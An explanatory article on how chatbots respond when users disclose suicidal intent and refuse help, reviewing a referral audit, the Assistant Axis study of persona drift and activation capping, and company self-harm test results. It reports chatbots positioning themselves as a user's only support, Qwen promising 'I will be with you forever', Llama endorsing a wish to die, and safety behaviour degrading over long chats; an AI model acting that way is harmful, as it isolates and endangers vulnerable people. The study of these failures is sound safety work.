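The persistence score penalizes a chatbot for pausing its referrals. The script changed the subject to medieval history as soon as one reply contained no referral, so a chatbot that first asked what was wrong scored zero, even if it would have brought up help again later. Claude Opus 5.5 may have lost points this way, since it returned to outside help in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped making referrals early, but it almost never returned to them.

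The severity of the disclosure made less difference than one might hope. Users who said they intended to die got, on average, 1.26 more rounds of referral than those who wished not to wake up. Severity mattered more after the subject changed, when chatbots brought up outside help again in 68% of the conversations that began with a stated intention to die and 40% of those that began with a passive wish.

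In all five chatbots for which Nepal and colleagues could compare an older and a newer version, the newer version gave up sooner. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and only slightly in the Gemini pair. In the two Claude pairs, it was already low in the older version. The audit can't show why persistence fell. A company might have trained its models to nag less or to accept what users say they want, and either change could have unintentionally reduced persistence.

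### Staying can replace outside help

Chatbots that stopped referring users to other help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Across the 17 chatbots, the rank correlation between persistence in referral and self-presentation as support was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a disclosure with crisis numbers for two countries. When the user preferred to keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere". It also asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help.

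That reply isn't cold in the way Ni and Yang object to, and it might greatly comfort a frightened person. But in it, the chatbot also accepts the role of a substitute for other people. Laypeople who train for meeting someone suicidal usually learn the opposite approach. They raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage the person to get help and then put them in touch with somebody who can give it. Anthropic's at-risk exception would keep all of these chats open, but keeping them open doesn't bring in anyone else.

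The correlation is less solid than it looks. Nepal and colleagues analysed ten features of replies, and their coding model, Grok 4.3, agreed least with their human coder on this one. When they gave 200 replies to other models to code, Grok 4.3 found the behaviour in 35% of them and Claude Opus 5 found it in 14.5% of those it managed to code. The two models also ranked the chatbots rather differently. Several of the 17 chatbots come from the same company, so they are not all independent cases. The scripted refusals also encourage the behaviour, because a user who writes "you're the only one I can actually talk to" is practically asking for a promise to stay. Real users write such things, but they also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot.

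### Repeating a referral can mean little attention

People who favour firm limits might prefer Gemini 3.7 Flash because it almost always continued to mention outside help. But after a refusal, it asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies and offered to keep talking in fewer than 1%. All 1,491 replies that contained text were different, so they weren't a fixed notice from a filter. The chat stayed open, but a user could easily have felt that nobody was listening. Similar repetition frustrated one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents.

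The chatbots rarely tried to find out why users were refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. The answer would often change which referral is suitable. The woman with a disability whom Tang and colleagues interviewed distrusted 988, so repeating the number would not have helped her. A chatbot that asked could have looked for a service that treats callers differently, or helped her think of a person she trusted.

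A chatbot can keep recommending help while also attending to the user's safety. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals, asked about safety in 97% of its replies, and nearly always advised the user to put anything dangerous out of reach. But in only 1.6% of its replies did it ask what kept the user from seeking care. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that was persistent, attended to safety, was clear about its own limits and asked about barriers to care.

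The four Claude models are the hardest to classify. They rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in 91% to 100% of their replies after a refusal. This may reflect close attention, but Nepal and colleagues instructed the coding model to count any question about the user's state, including how they felt or what had happened, so Claude may not have asked about a plan every time. The percentages are also based on little more than one reply per conversation, because Claude usually dropped the referral straight away and the script then changed the subject.

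Users of the Claude app may see different behavior, because Nepal and colleagues tested every model through a developer service without a system prompt. In its prompt for Opus 4.8, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, had regressed somewhat in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's prompt had largely fixed this. The audit is good evidence of how models behave by default, but the people most likely to confide in them use apps that add prompts, classifiers and crisis banners.

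The user in these conversations was scripted, so nobody was helped or hurt. The scripted user had no age or history, never explained a refusal and never softened. A real person might agree to call after the third suggestion, or close the app after the second. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and their ranking shouldn't be read as a ranking of safety.

### What changes in a long conversation

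In these short conversations, the user sent at most about 22 messages, whereas the Raines allege that their son and ChatGPT came to exchange hundreds a day. On the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

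That is a worse failure than dropping a referral, because the chatbot becomes a source of danger. It is also the best reason to think a chat can go on too long. OpenAI didn't say how often it happened or after how many messages.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a cause inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer questions in its ordinary role as an assistant and while playing up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the characters' average activations from the assistant's to get a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its ordinary one.

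They then tracked the models' position on this axis during simulated conversations. Three more capable models took turns playing the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed close to their ordinary state while helping with code or writing. They drifted well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened with every pairing of target model and simulated user.

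The drift depended on more than the conversation's length. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Disclosures of vulnerability moved the model away from its ordinary state, while practical questions kept it close. If the same is true of commercial chatbots, closing a chat and making the user start again would help less than one might expect, because the first painful thing they wrote in the new chat could move the model again. The effect of the latest message also can't be cleanly separated from that of earlier ones, since what people write depends on what came before.

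Turning the conversation to practical tasks might steady the model. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen had taken on the role of a criminal information broker, and a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it out of that role. Helping a distressed user draft a message to her sister is similarly practical, so the handoff in Ni and Yang's CCS could conceivably improve the model's replies as well as help the user, though nobody has tested this.

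### Does drift lead to harm?

Drift matters to users only if the replies get worse. Lu and colleagues tested this by having Qwen play a character for one turn and then sending it a harmful request. Qwen complied more often when its first reply was further from its ordinary assistant state, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But a model can drift without becoming harmful: an angel and a demon character were about equally far from that state, and only the demon gave many harmful answers.

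Those requests concerned things like ransomware. Lu and colleagues' evidence on distressed users consists of individual conversations. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma and gradually withdrew from everyone else. Qwen told the user "I will be with you forever" and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. In another, Llama began cautiously with a user who was growing attached to it, later claimed a special relationship with them, and finally endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. Both are extreme versions of the audit's pattern of chatbots taking the place of other people.

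Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift without ending the chat, using a method they call activation capping. The method sets a floor, *τ*, near the model's usual position on the axis. When the model's current position, *s*, falls below *τ*, the method adds *τ* − *s* in the assistant direction, which raises the model back to the floor. Otherwise it changes nothing. They applied this at several layers for every word the model processed.

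Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability, including one of emotional intelligence. But that figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it doesn't show how much capping would help people in distress. When Lu and colleagues replayed the two conversations about isolation with capping switched on, Qwen encouraged contact with other people and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. The replay kept the simulated users' messages the same, though a real person might have responded differently to a better reply.

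The three models are much weaker than current commercial ones and didn't use step-by-step reasoning, so the experiments don't establish how often today's products drift. They do give a plausible explanation of why staying in the conversation can go wrong, and a reason to think that a company could sometimes repair the model instead of closing the chat.

### Self-harm tests of recent models

Companies' own tests come closer to current products. OpenAI simulates long conversations in which another model plays a realistic but difficult user, and measures the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with its safety policy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a 6 August update to ChatGPT, gives the results for self-harm.

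| Model in ChatGPT | Replies that complied with policy in long self-harm tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% |

The share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly and ran them without the product's extra safeguards, so the percentages greatly overstate how often ordinary users get an unsafe reply.

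Scoring each reply separately can also make a long conversation look safer than it is. If failures occurred at random, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one failure 29% of the time at the June rate and 65% of the time at the August rate. Failures probably cluster in the worst conversations, which would make both figures too high. Even so, a user who stays for hundreds of messages depends on the model getting nearly every reply right.

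Newer models have not been consistently safer. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. That figure comes from different tests, so it can't be compared with the August scores. But the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in September 2026 stopped making referrals sooner than GPT-5.6 did in Nepal and colleagues' audit.

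Anthropic has recently reported similarly uneven results. It judged that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, behaved much like Opus 4.8 in longer test conversations about harmful subjects in general, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in such conversations. Both models handled harmful requests better with the app's system prompt than without it.

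In an older test, Anthropic took real conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles, including some that earlier Claude models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Changing course is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. All three models date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several newer ones since. The differences among the three still suggest that switching a troubled conversation to a better model can put it right in many cases where the old model would have carried on as before.

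### Four options for one person

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to die. The chatbot gives her a crisis number, but she says she would rather keep talking to it. The company can let the chat continue unchanged, limit it, transfer it to a person, or end it.

Continuing the conversation unchanged respects what she asked for and avoids another rejection. It may also get her through the night, as one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents said a chat had done. But the chatbot could become her only support, or its replies could get worse as the night goes on. The evidence would favour this option only if studies found that people who talk without restriction are less suicidal by the end of the chat and a week later, and that they turn to other people at least as often as those whose chatbots kept suggesting it.

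If the company continues the chat with limits, the chatbot keeps talking to her about how she feels but refuses anything that would help her die. It asks what puts her off calling, and later mentions other people again without making every reply about them. The company could also move her to a more careful model. The audit suggests that most of these behaviours exist in current chatbots, though no single chatbot combines them. A fair test would compare this approach with simply repeating the referral, and count how many people contact someone and how many leave the chat in frustration. The limits would also have to hold over hundreds of messages, and OpenAI's August scores are a reason to test that again with every new model.

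A handover would bring in someone who can judge how much danger she is in and act on it. She also wouldn't have to make a call, the step she has refused. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, and warned that this would take time. She might still feel betrayed, having said that she wanted to talk to the chatbot. The relevant evidence is how many users keep talking once a human joins, how long they wait for that person, and whether their intent to die falls while they talk. If most leave as soon as the person arrives, the handover works like an abrupt ending for them. Asking users first would probably keep more of them in the conversation, but some would refuse the handover.

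Ending the chat is hardest to justify in her current situation, because the chatbot has done nothing dangerous and she has said she doesn't want to talk to anyone else. It would be easier to justify if the chatbot had started to endorse her death or tell her how to bring it about, and neither a correction nor a different model could stop it. The company would then be removing a source of harm, but she could open a new chat a minute later, and the model there might have no information about the danger she is in. The notes that OpenAI keeps about warning signs in earlier chats could provide that information. In the company's tests, these and related changes raised safe responses about suicide and self-harm across several chats by 39%.

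The case for ending conversations would be strongest if people whose chatbots ended the conversation did better over the following days than similar people whose chatbots stayed and kept to firm limits. Ending a conversation would easily look safer than continuing with a chatbot that encouraged suicide, so that comparison would be little help in judging whether a chatbot that keeps to firm limits should stay.
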